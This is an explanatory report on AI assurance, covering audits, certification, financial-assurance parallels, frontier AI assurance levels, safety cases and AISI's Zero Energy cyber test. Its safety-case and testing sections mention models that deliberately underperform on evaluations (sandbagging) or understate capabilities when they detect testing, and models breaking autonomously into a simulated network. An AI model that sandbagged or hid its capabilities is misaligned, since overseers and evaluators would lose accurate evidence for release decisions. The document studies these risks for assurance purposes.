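# AI assurance: assessing and communicating whether AI systems deserve trust

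## What does "AI assurance" mean?

*Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines AI assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before it was applied to AI. Assurance should give evidence to people who buy AI systems, regulate them or are affected by their decisions, since they can seldom check the maker's claims themselves.

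DSIT illustrates the idea with an imaginary company that has trained an AI system to sift job applications. Measuring means that an auditor collects data on who applied and who got through, along with any records of how the company built the system. Suppose 40% of applicants from one district pass and only 20% from another. Evaluating means working out why the gap exists and whether it is acceptable. The first district may simply have more qualified applicants, or the system may rely on home address, which can stand in for ethnicity, age or disability. In the second case, somebody has to judge the gap against a benchmark for what is acceptable. Communicating means telling the people who need to know in a form they can use, such as a report for the board or, some day, a certificate that applicants can look up. In DSIT's version, the auditor finds that the system favours candidates from a certain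 area and helps the developers correct it.

DSIT says assurance can assess a model, its training data, the wider system that contains the model (as ChatGPT contains GPT-4) or the setting in which an organisation uses that system. A model that ranks job candidates sensibly can still do harm if recruiters reject everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications.

### Trust and trustworthiness

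The reasoning behind the definition predates DSIT's guide. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the UK government's advisory body on data and AI, set it out in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). Justified trust requires both trust, meaning that people rely on a system, and trustworthiness, meaning that the system deserves that reliance. Recruiters may trust a biased tool for sifting applicants, which the CDEI calls misplaced trust. They may also refuse to use a sound one and lose its benefits, which is unjustified mistrust.

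The fourth combination, distrust of a system that does not deserve trust, gets less attention than it should. A working assurance regime ought to produce a fair amount of it. The CDEI allowed for this, writing that evidence should let people direct their trust or distrust accordingly. DSIT was less careful in 2024 when it described techniques that help organisations "communicate that their systems are trustworthy", which seems to assume a favourable result before anything has been measured.

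According to the CDEI, an organisation that wants justified trust in its system must solve two problems. The information problem is how to evaluate reliably and consistently whether the system deserves trust. The communication problem is how to convey the evidence to other people at a level of complexity they can handle. A thorough technical report doesn't solve the communication problem if nobody outside the engineering team can follow it. A website badge with no testing behind it is worse, because it is easy to understand and can lead people to trust a system that nobody has evaluated.

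People need different information from AI assurance depending on their role. In *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), the CDEI distinguished three groups: executives, who must decide whether to buy a system and then answer for it; frontline users, who need enough confidence to work with it; and the people it affects, who need to understand enough to exercise their rights. The CDEI also expected disagreement over responsibility. Developers may think executives are responsible for using the tool properly, while executives expect developers to have made it work.

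Trust also depends on what a system is used for. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes trust as contextual and dynamic. For example, good evidence about how the sifter handles warehouse vacancies is little guide to how it will handle graduate recruitment, or the same vacancies after the sifter is updated.

### The range of techniques

The CDEI arranged assurance techniques along a spectrum, from those for highly uncertain questions, where the assessor has to use judgement, to those for properties that can be measured or proved.

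Impact assessment belongs at the uncertain end. Before deployment, an organisation works through the effects a system might have on equality, human rights, the environment and so on. Canada's federal government requires its departments to do this for automated decision systems, with a questionnaire that in 2021 had 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation and produced an impact level. A completed assessment shows that people considered a set of possible harms and wrote down what they would do about them. It cannot show that the harms will stay away. The CDEI's solution was that an assurer can vouch for the process and the mitigations, which is a more modest thing than vouching for the future. (Risk assessment, as the CDEI uses the term, concerns threats to the organisation itself, such as damage to its reputation.)

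A bias audit examines inputs and outputs that already exist. The method draws heavily on discrimination research, in which sociologists sent employers two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compared the replies. An auditor can run the same test on the CV sifter thousands of times. The audit measures the difference between groups in the data the auditor had. It doesn't settle whether that difference is unfair, and DSIT concedes that most bias audits measure only technical or statistical notions of fairness.

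In a compliance audit, the assessor checks whether an organisation follows a set of rules, which may be its own policies or the law. This works best when there can be no dispute about what the rules require. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, wants every rule to be binary, so that an organisation either complies or does not, and unambiguous enough to measure. However, an organisation can comply fully with rules that do not address the main danger.

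Conformity assessment is the form of assurance used in product safety. Assessors use testing, inspection or certification to show that a product meets specified requirements, usually before it goes on sale. The finding covers only those requirements. It can also become out of date, so the kind of certification scheme DSIT describes checks the manufacturer's continuing production as well as the product.

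Performance testing compares a system's results with numerical targets set in advance. It gives firm results for the cases tested, but any conclusion about other cases is an inference. Such inferences have become less reliable for the most capable models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful capabilities.

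In formal verification, at the far end, mathematicians or software tools prove that a system satisfies a stated requirement. DSIT's example is a bank that hires a consultancy to verify an updated model for assessing mortgage applications. The consultancy might prove that raising an applicant's income, with everything else held fixed, never lowers the score. A correct proof covers every possible applicant, which testing in practice cannot. But the requirement has to be exact before anyone can prove it. Verifiers can sometimes prove that a model meets one particular statistical definition of fairness, but no proof can show that it was the right definition to choose. The CDEI's conclusion that nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair is therefore slightly too strong.

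DSIT's guide also says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", which is hard to reconcile with this range. Taken literally, it would make any impact assessment based on a home-made questionnaire advice rather than assurance. But DSIT lists impact assessment among its techniques and gives the example of a waste company that adapts a public toolkit for the purpose. The CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) had handled the matter better. It separated compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, which starts from an open question about how the system works and what could go wrong. Compliance assurance includes certification, compliance audit and formal verification. Risk assurance includes impact assessment, bias audit and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The CDEI thought that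 independent third parties were essential for compliance assurance but only useful for risk assurance. It also warned against using either kind for the other's purpose, as when people expect an audit to settle open-ended ethical questions.

### Audit, evaluation, certification and accreditation

"Audit" is the most loosely used of these terms. In *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), the CDEI complained that people were using it for two quite different activities: checking an organisation's records and conduct, which comes from financial auditing, and the bias audit, which comes from social science. Both involve assessment against stated criteria, which is the most useful general meaning of the word.

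"Evaluation" has broader and narrower meanings. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, uses it as an umbrella term and treats audits as one type of evaluation. Researchers who work on advanced models more often mean a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network. An evaluation in that sense supplies evidence for assurance, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and tell the people who depend on the answer.

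Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, service, organisation or person has met a standard. Accreditation is a higher body's confirmation that the certifier, or a testing laboratory, is competent. In Britain that higher body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits asbestos-testing laboratories, for instance. Accreditation would therefore apply to whoever certified the sifter, rather than to the sifter itself. According to DSIT, UKAS cannot accredit firms that sell "assurance as a service", because it may also have to review those firms' clients, which would create a conflict of interest.

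Assurance is also classified by who carries it out. In first-party assurance, the organisation responsible for the system assesses it. In second-party assurance, the customer or user who relies on the system does so, and in third-party assurance the assessor is independent of both. The CDEI argued that first- and second-party assurance will often fail to produce justified trust, because the business interests of those involved give outsiders reason to doubt the result. These labels are not used consistently, though. NTIA writes of a "contracted second party", so a consultancy hired by the developer could be a third party under the definitions above but a second party under NTIA's. NTIA's entry on audits is also slightly inconsistent, because it accepts that organisations can audit themselves but then reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations.

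### How the term spread

The CDEI began its programme on AI assurance in 2020. In April 2021 it described assurance as a set of governance mechanisms that help third parties to trust in the compliance and risk of a system or organisation. When it later published a portfolio of example techniques, Computer Weekly reported its definition as "measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria". In 2024 DSIT kept the three verbs but applied them to trustworthiness instead of relevant criteria. The earlier definition set a less ambitious goal that was easier to meet, because an assessor can establish that a system meets certain criteria, but establishing that it is trustworthy also requires choosing the right criteria. The CDEI has since become DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

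In the United States, NTIA combined the British usage with an older one from software assurance. Its glossary defines AI assurance as the product of informational and evaluative practices that can provide "justified confidence" that a system operates in context as claimed and in a trustworthy way. NTIA took the roadmap from the CDEI and the phrase "justified confidence" from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE had found the phrase in international standards for software assurance.

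MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025) defines assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. Managing risk includes changing the system, so an engineer who repairs a fault is doing assurance. Under DSIT's definition, the repair is an improvement to the system, and assurance is finding out and reporting how good the system is afterwards. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, also includes risk management in the assurance process, but it uses the word "assurance" on its own to mean the grounds on which people can be sufficiently confident that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk.

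Two American research institutes work on the same problems but mostly use other words. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a line of research, first called "AI Assessment" and now *Assessment*, that covers standards, testing, auditing and certification, much the same subjects that DSIT groups under assurance. RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI in the UK and the US*, published in May 2024, uses "tools for trustworthy AI", which DSIT gives as the common name for assurance techniques and standards taken together. It recommends that people in the two countries agree on a common vocabulary. Another RAND report, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), suggests that large purchasers, investors and insurers build safety criteria into "procurement, due diligence, and assurance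 processes", but the phrase seems to refer to ordinary business checks.

### The older meaning in AI safety

AI safety researchers were already using "assurance" for something else. On 27 September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind published a post that divided the field's problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains these categories with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the designers reward the robot for collecting dirt and it learns to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt again, that is a specification problem. If it breaks the first vase it encounters, that is a robustness problem. Assurance problems concern whether people can understand the robot and keep control of it, for example by reading its policy (the rules it uses to choose actions) or switching it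 off safely.

CSET adopted the same three categories in 2021 for its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, but defined assurance more narrowly, as the requirement that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. This definition left out the off switch. In that series, Rudner and Toner (2021) present interpretability, the study of how machine learning systems reach their outputs, as the main route to assurance. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) derived its categories partly from DeepMind's, but replaced assurance with interpretability.

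Assurance in the older sense is largely a quality that designers build into a system, while DSIT uses the word for the process of assessing a system and reporting the results. The process depends partly on the quality, since an auditor will struggle to assess a model that nobody can interpret. Technical usage has also moved towards the process meaning. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes assurance as the broader process of determining whether a system performs as expected, but adds that this requires proper design and implementation as well as checking.

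### The complaint about vocabulary

"AI assurance" has so many meanings that people misunderstand each other. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties non-profit in Washington, Bogen (2025) objects that people use terms such as "assurance", "audit" and "red teaming" so interchangeably that the terms may lose any specific meaning. She credits DSIT and NTIA with useful work on the subject, but the confusion the CDEI had noticed in 2021 evidently persisted.

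Her example is red teaming. A company looking for harms it has not thought of needs a broad mix of testers who can choose what to try, while a company testing whether a particular safeguard holds may do better with a few specialists and a strict protocol. Both will report that they "red-teamed" the model, and a reader who mistakes one kind of test for the other will draw the wrong conclusion about what has been ruled out.

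Bogen suggests paying less attention to what an assessment is called and more to its scope and independence. Scope ranges from an open exploration of possible harms to a check of a single metric against a defined threshold. Independence depends on whether the developer controls what the assessors examine, ask and publish. In DSIT's audit of the recruitment sifter, the question is narrow, the auditor agrees the scope with the company's own staff, and the same auditor later helps to fix the faults it found. DSIT calls this a third-party audit, and it is one by DSIT's definition, but it falls well short of what Bogen means by high independence.

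## What does AI assurance borrow from financial assurance?

Accountants have set out what an assessment must contain to count as assurance. Their main text is an international framework from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), published in Australia as AUASB's *Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2020). The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) adds detailed requirements for subjects other than past financial results. The CDEI adopted the framework's five elements for AI in 2021 because it thought accountancy set out the requirements most clearly. Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), says in ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that assessors can apply ISAE 3000 to AI but that it may not be sufficient.

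### The five elements, with an invented example

Suppose a company sells a tool that selects job applicants for interview. Employers who might buy it want to know whether it treats men and women alike. The company states that the tool selects women at no less than 0.80 times the rate at which it selects men, and it hires an assessor to check. In the assessor's sample the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

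An assurance engagement needs three parties, a practitioner, a responsible party and intended users. Here they are the assessor, the company and the employers. The company may be one of the users but not the only one. This requirement is weaker than third-party assurance because, as ICAEW explains, the responsible party and the users can be the managers and the board of a single organisation. The practitioner may also limit the intended users to major stakeholders with common interests. This could easily exclude rejected applicants, who have the most to lose from a biased tool.

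**Subject matter.** The thing under assessment must be identifiable, and assessors must be able to measure it consistently. In the example, the conclusion depends on which subject the parties choose. If the subject is how the tool treated these 200 people, the ratio is exactly 0.70, the company's statement is false and no estimation is needed. But employers care about how this version of the tool treats applicants for this kind of job in general, and for that question the 200 are only a sample.

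**Suitable criteria.** Criteria are the benchmarks used for the measurement, here a ratio of 0.80. The framework requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the users. The 0.80 criterion is easy to understand, and two assessors with the same data would calculate the same ratio. It may be incomplete, because a tool could meet it while choosing poor candidates or rejecting every disabled applicant. The practitioner has to decide whether such gaps matter to the users.

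**Sufficient and appropriate evidence.** Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness refers to its quality. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's runs from about 0.47 to 1.04. This sample is too small to show whether the tool meets the criterion, because the result is compatible with selecting women at half the rate for men or slightly favouring women. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.62 to 0.79, which is entirely below 0.80, so the tool fails. A larger sample would not help if the company had hand-picked the applicants, and AUASB warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

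The practitioner must state a **conclusion** clearly in a written report. With the large sample, the conclusion would be adverse, meaning that the company's statement is wrong. With the small sample, the assessor lacks sufficient evidence for a clean conclusion. The IAASB requires a practitioner in that position to qualify the conclusion (approving the statement "except for" some matter), decline to give one (a disclaimer) or withdraw. A disclaimer fits best here because the missing evidence bears on the only question asked.

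### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. Limited assurance involves less work and a higher risk.

Reasonable and limited assurance also differ in their wording. Suppose the tool had selected 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.95 and an interval of about 0.85 to 1.06. An assessor giving reasonable assurance could write that, in their opinion, the company's statement is fairly stated in all material respects. An assessor giving limited assurance, who might only have read the company's test report and questioned its engineers, would write that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. A hurried reader could take the two sentences to mean the same thing, although an assessor who had checked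 very little could still write the second. The IAASB therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and to say that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

AUASB treats the risk as a matter of professional judgement. Neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a percentage, so the 95% interval in the example does not define reasonable assurance. Limited assurance covers an especially wide range, from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance.

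Limited assurance also doesn't solve the problem of having too little data. An assessor who notices the 0.70 in the small sample has grounds to suspect that the statement is wrong and must investigate further. An assessor who set out to give reasonable assurance can't switch to limited assurance just because there isn't enough evidence. A criterion that is unsuitable for one level of assurance is also unsuitable for the other.

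### Why an assessor needs criteria

Without the 0.80 criterion, the assessor could still use the failed test's 2,000 applicants to report that the ratio probably lies between 0.62 and 0.79, but could not say whether the tool passes. An assessor who thinks any ratio above 0.60 is tolerable would approve the tool, while one who expects at least 0.80 would reject it on the same data. The employers would be relying on the assessor's opinion about fairness, which they could have asked for without any testing.

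The UK government guide includes the slogan that without standards there is only advice. The CDEI had made the same argument in 2021, writing that AI "auditing" without commonly accepted standards was closer to advisory work.

Under the accounting rules, criteria don't have to be published standards. They can come from a contract or an internal code of conduct, or the parties can write them for a single engagement, so long as they are suitable and the users can see them. "Without criteria we have advice" would therefore be a more accurate version of the claim, though advice isn't the only alternative. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, a practitioner carries out specified tests and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. An assessor who reported only the interval would be doing something similar.

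### Where the comparison strains

A company's annual accounts describe a year that is over, but employers buy a hiring tool to use on next year's applicants, and the tool may have a new model inside it a week after the assessor signs the report. An accountant's conclusion about a process covers only the period examined and does not predict whether the process will keep working. The IAASB expects practitioners to respond if they later learn of facts that would have changed the report, but does not require them to look for such facts.

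In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose conclusions that expire. Each report would list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the certification would lapse or go back for review when one of them stopped holding. Periodic reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as governance, and automated monitoring would cover things that change quickly. For the hiring tool, retraining the model would suspend the finding until somebody repeated the test. Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Accountants call an error material if it could reasonably influence users' decisions, and the same standard could apply to updates. But an assessor may not know whether an update has moved the ratio across 0.80 without testing again, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no consensus exists on what should trigger recertification.

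AI assurance also has few agreed thresholds for what is acceptable. In ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), Mark Cankett, a partner at Deloitte, says that finance has had more than 200 years to develop its approach to assurance. AI has had very little time. DSIT's guide lists standards that could help bias auditors decide how much bias is acceptable, but they are the same two documents it lists for measuring bias. In 2021 the CDEI expected people to agree on measurements before they set performance thresholds, and doubted that universal thresholds would ever exist.

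Its answer was to begin with process standards, which set out how an organisation should manage its work. Early sustainability schemes similarly certified farming practices, which inspectors could observe more easily than the effects of farming on the environment. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the management system through which an organisation governs its AI. The British Standards Institution already certifies organisations against it. Such a certificate gives an assessor something definite to check, but the company in the example could hold one and still sell a tool with a ratio of 0.70. The CDEI's defence is that performance tests show whether a system meets its requirements but not whether the requirements were any good, and most accidents involving software go back to bad requirements. A well-run management process might catch those, which is a good reason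 to use both kinds of standard but not to accept the process certificate alone.

Some subject matter is a value judgement. Fairness means something different in distributing advertisements than in distributing medical treatment, and the CDEI warned that imposing one objective criterion across such settings could do harm. Accountants have a milder version of this problem. One assessor might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results. The CDEI says that when the question is subjective, the users must set the criteria or at least agree to them. The assessor then checks facts against a value judgement that somebody else has made openly. This works when the users agree among themselves, but employers and rejected applicants may well disagree.

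Finally, assessors may need to see a system's data, algorithm, change controls and governance records, and a company may refuse for fear of losing trade secrets. Under the accounting rules, a practitioner may not give a clean conclusion when one of the parties has blocked necessary evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They present this as established practice, but it goes further than ISAE 3000, under which blocked evidence leads to a qualification, a disclaimer or a resignation. An adverse conclusion requires the practitioner to judge that the statement is wrong.

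### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues replace accountancy's two levels of assurance with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The AALs are for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. The levels differ in what auditors can see and how much they still have to assume.

| Level | Access | Remaining assumptions | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
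|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly with one system; auditors can query several versions but not inspect the internals, and see some company documents | The company's own statements are largely true | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records and staff across the company | The sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | Early to mid-2026 |
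| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

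The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Accountants use this negative form for limited assurance, and it has the same weakness here. At AAL-2, auditors could say they had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels.

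They call AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible because both are meant to detect deliberate deception, and many of the necessary tools do not exist in usable form. At AAL-3, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power well enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. They would also need reliable ways to study the internals of every model. Companies would need a secure way to open their systems to outsiders, and one promising tool had been tried only on small, non-production systems. AAL-4 adds checks on the chips themselves and assumes that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. It would probably also need government involvement. The dates in the table for these two levels depend on significant investment starting soon.

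The AAL scale's main advantage is that it shows readers what the auditors took on trust, which the phrase "reasonable assurance" does not. A drawback is that it combines the level of assurance with the subject matter, since higher levels bring more confidence and also cover more of the company. Accountancy keeps the two separate, so a practitioner can give reasonable assurance about something very narrow. A two-year investigation of a single safeguard has no obvious place on the AAL scale. No level can make up for missing criteria either, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted and sufficiently detailed set.

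### A trial on two systems

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, adapted the approach for more ordinary AI and tried it out. Assessors interview everyone from the leaders who commissioned a system to the people it affects, and collect its data, code and documentation. They then grade each stage of the system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading", grading the process and the outcome separately. Finally, they give the whole system one of four ratings, from lowest to highest: inadequate access (equivalent to an accountant's disclaimer), failure to meet baseline expectations, meeting the baseline without evidence of best practice, and meeting best practice.

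Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University applied the framework to two tools. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The second was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. They also presented the framework to six practitioners for comment.

The interviews revealed that the firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. One of its designers described the tool as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, an employee who used the tool there wanted to know how it affected people but could not find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in what people remembered about both projects. Kim and colleagues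 conclude that assurance is most valuable early, when an organisation is still deciding whether to build a system.

The practitioners mostly found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. However, one thought it too high-level, another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Three expected errors, and one possible cause was inconsistent judgement between assessors. Such inconsistency would affect whether the grades are reliable criteria in the accountants' sense.

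This is thin evidence that the process works, and Kim and colleagues call it exploratory. The first system was already out of use, and its interviews had helped to shape the grading scheme, so it was not an independent test. The six practitioners came from the team's contacts and their referrals, and judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Nobody from the communities affected by either system took part. Most seriously, the researchers did not collect data, performance figures or documentation from either system. They tested the interviews but not the assessment of outcomes, which was supposed to set the framework apart. On its own scale, a system examined in that way would seem to deserve the rating for inadequate access. (PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the centre that helped to fund the work.)

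### Is an audit a kind of assurance?

Kim and colleagues say they take their vocabulary from business accounting. They say that an audit there checks a company's statements and records, while assurance examines the processes that produced them. Under this distinction, AI audits are retrospective, punitive and concerned with outcomes. Assurance covers processes as well as outcomes, continues throughout a system's life and helps the organisation improve.

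The accounting framework treats audits as a type of assurance. The full title of ISAE 3000 refers to "Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information", which makes sense only if audits and reviews are assurance engagements too. Assurance can cover financial results as well as processes, and it isn't necessarily gentle, since a practitioner can reach an adverse conclusion. The constructive side of the proposal is the hardest to reconcile with this framework. A practitioner may add recommendations to an assurance report but must keep them separate from the conclusion, and work meant to help the client improve is normally consulting, which the IAASB excludes from assurance.

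Kim and colleagues accept that an audit can be one element of assurance, and they chose the word "assurance" to encourage voluntary improvement. But readers from AI and accounting could draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who follows Kim and colleagues' usage would expect assurance to involve more than an audit. An accountant, for whom a financial audit already gives reasonable assurance, could take "assurance, but not an audit" to mean a limited engagement that rests on much less evidence.

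## How does AI assurance relate to safety cases?

Engineers who work on reactors and aircraft also use the word "assurance", and their tradition centres on the safety case. This document presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

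A safety case is one kind of assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The claim doesn't have to be about safety, so a company could write an assurance case that its hiring tool treats men and women alike.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often set out these cases in a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. For the hiring tool, the claim is that it meets the 0.80 criterion, and a test that gives a ratio of 0.95 is evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, in this case that the test applicants resemble the people who will apply to real employers. If the company found all its test applicants at one university, the argument fails even though the test result is accurate.

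*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, on the assumption that together they cover all of it. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier to test, for example a claim about real applicants with one about test applicants. This assumes that the substitute is a good one. The developer should write such assumptions down as "side-claims". A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

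### An argument and an assessment

A safety case is an argument, and an assurance engagement is an assessment, which can include reviewing a safety case and reporting whether the argument is sound. The same test results can serve as evidence in both. But a developer can write a safety case that no outsider reads, and an assessor can test a product that has no safety case.

| | Safety case | Assurance engagement |
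|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Usually the developer | The practitioner, who writes a report |
| Who judges | Whoever decides on release, such as executives or a regulator, sometimes with outside reviewers | The practitioner, on behalf of the intended users |
| Criteria | A level of acceptable risk, which the case must state and defend | Benchmarks that are suitable and available to the users |
| If no standard exists | The developer argues for its own threshold | The parties write suitable criteria, or the practitioner cannot give an assurance conclusion |

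The last row matters most for AI. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking a given level of risk demands. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide how much is enough. A safety case suits this situation better than an assurance engagement does, because the developer can defend the threshold as part of the argument. But the developer may choose a threshold its system already meets. Goemans and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that somebody else has decided what risk is acceptable, so their top claim depends on a threshold they don't define.

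### An inability argument

The template by Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), sets out an inability argument. In this argument, the developer claims that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability. They chose inability because it was the simplest argument available and developers already relied on it, often without spelling it out.

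The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The first supporting sub-claim is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, "even absent safeguards". The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Together they cover every attack, since an attack is either conventional or novel.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone without technical expertise uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and does it as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer should test the easiest harmful scenarios first, on the reasoning that a system too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

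The developer can't test the model on a real power grid and instead uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system. Evaluators measure how well non-experts and apprentices do unaided and set a threshold between the two groups' results. They then give the model good tools and prompts and check whether it stays below that threshold.

Novel attacks are harder to address because developers cannot write tests for attacks nobody has thought of. So the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, without an argument connecting them. This is a good objection, because monitoring for novel attacks might limit the damage from one but would not show that the risk is absent.

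Goemans and colleagues list many defeaters of their own:

- Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the system does badly on.
- Governments may keep the relevant attack methods secret, so the list of scenarios has gaps.
- Weak prompting may hide what the model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging).
- A hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators and get more out of the same model.
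- A novel attack may do its harm before anyone responds, and the developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable product.

In 2024, they thought models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. They left attacks by AI systems acting on their own for later research, and called such capabilities speculative.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by AI systems acting on their own. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has built for testing models. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier networks, and AISI did not plant a way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

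AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and published the results on 1 December. The model broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

If OpenAI had tried to use the template for GPT-6.2 Astra, with Zero Energy as the proxy task, the argument would have failed at its lowest claim, that the model scores below the threshold. The reasoning above that claim would be unaffected, but the sub-claim about conventional attacks and the top claim would have no evidence to support them. Weak prompting and sandbagging would not matter here, because they explain how a capable model could fail a test, and this model passed.

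AISI switched the models' safeguards off, so its results do not describe what the public can do with them. That caveat doesn't help an inability argument, which is supposed to hold without safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports two more relevant caveats: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The developer could therefore argue that Zero Energy is a poor substitute for a defended company, and it would be fair to say that the result does not prove GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any real firm. But the developer has to show that the model lacks the capability, and discounting one test it passed does not show that. Other tests offer the developer little help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier Astra model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34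 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy doesn't establish that it was safe either, because the template calls for testing the easiest harmful scenarios and Zero Energy is AISI's hardest. Even the older GPT-5.5 had beaten one of AISI's small, undefended networks in 3 of 10 attempts.

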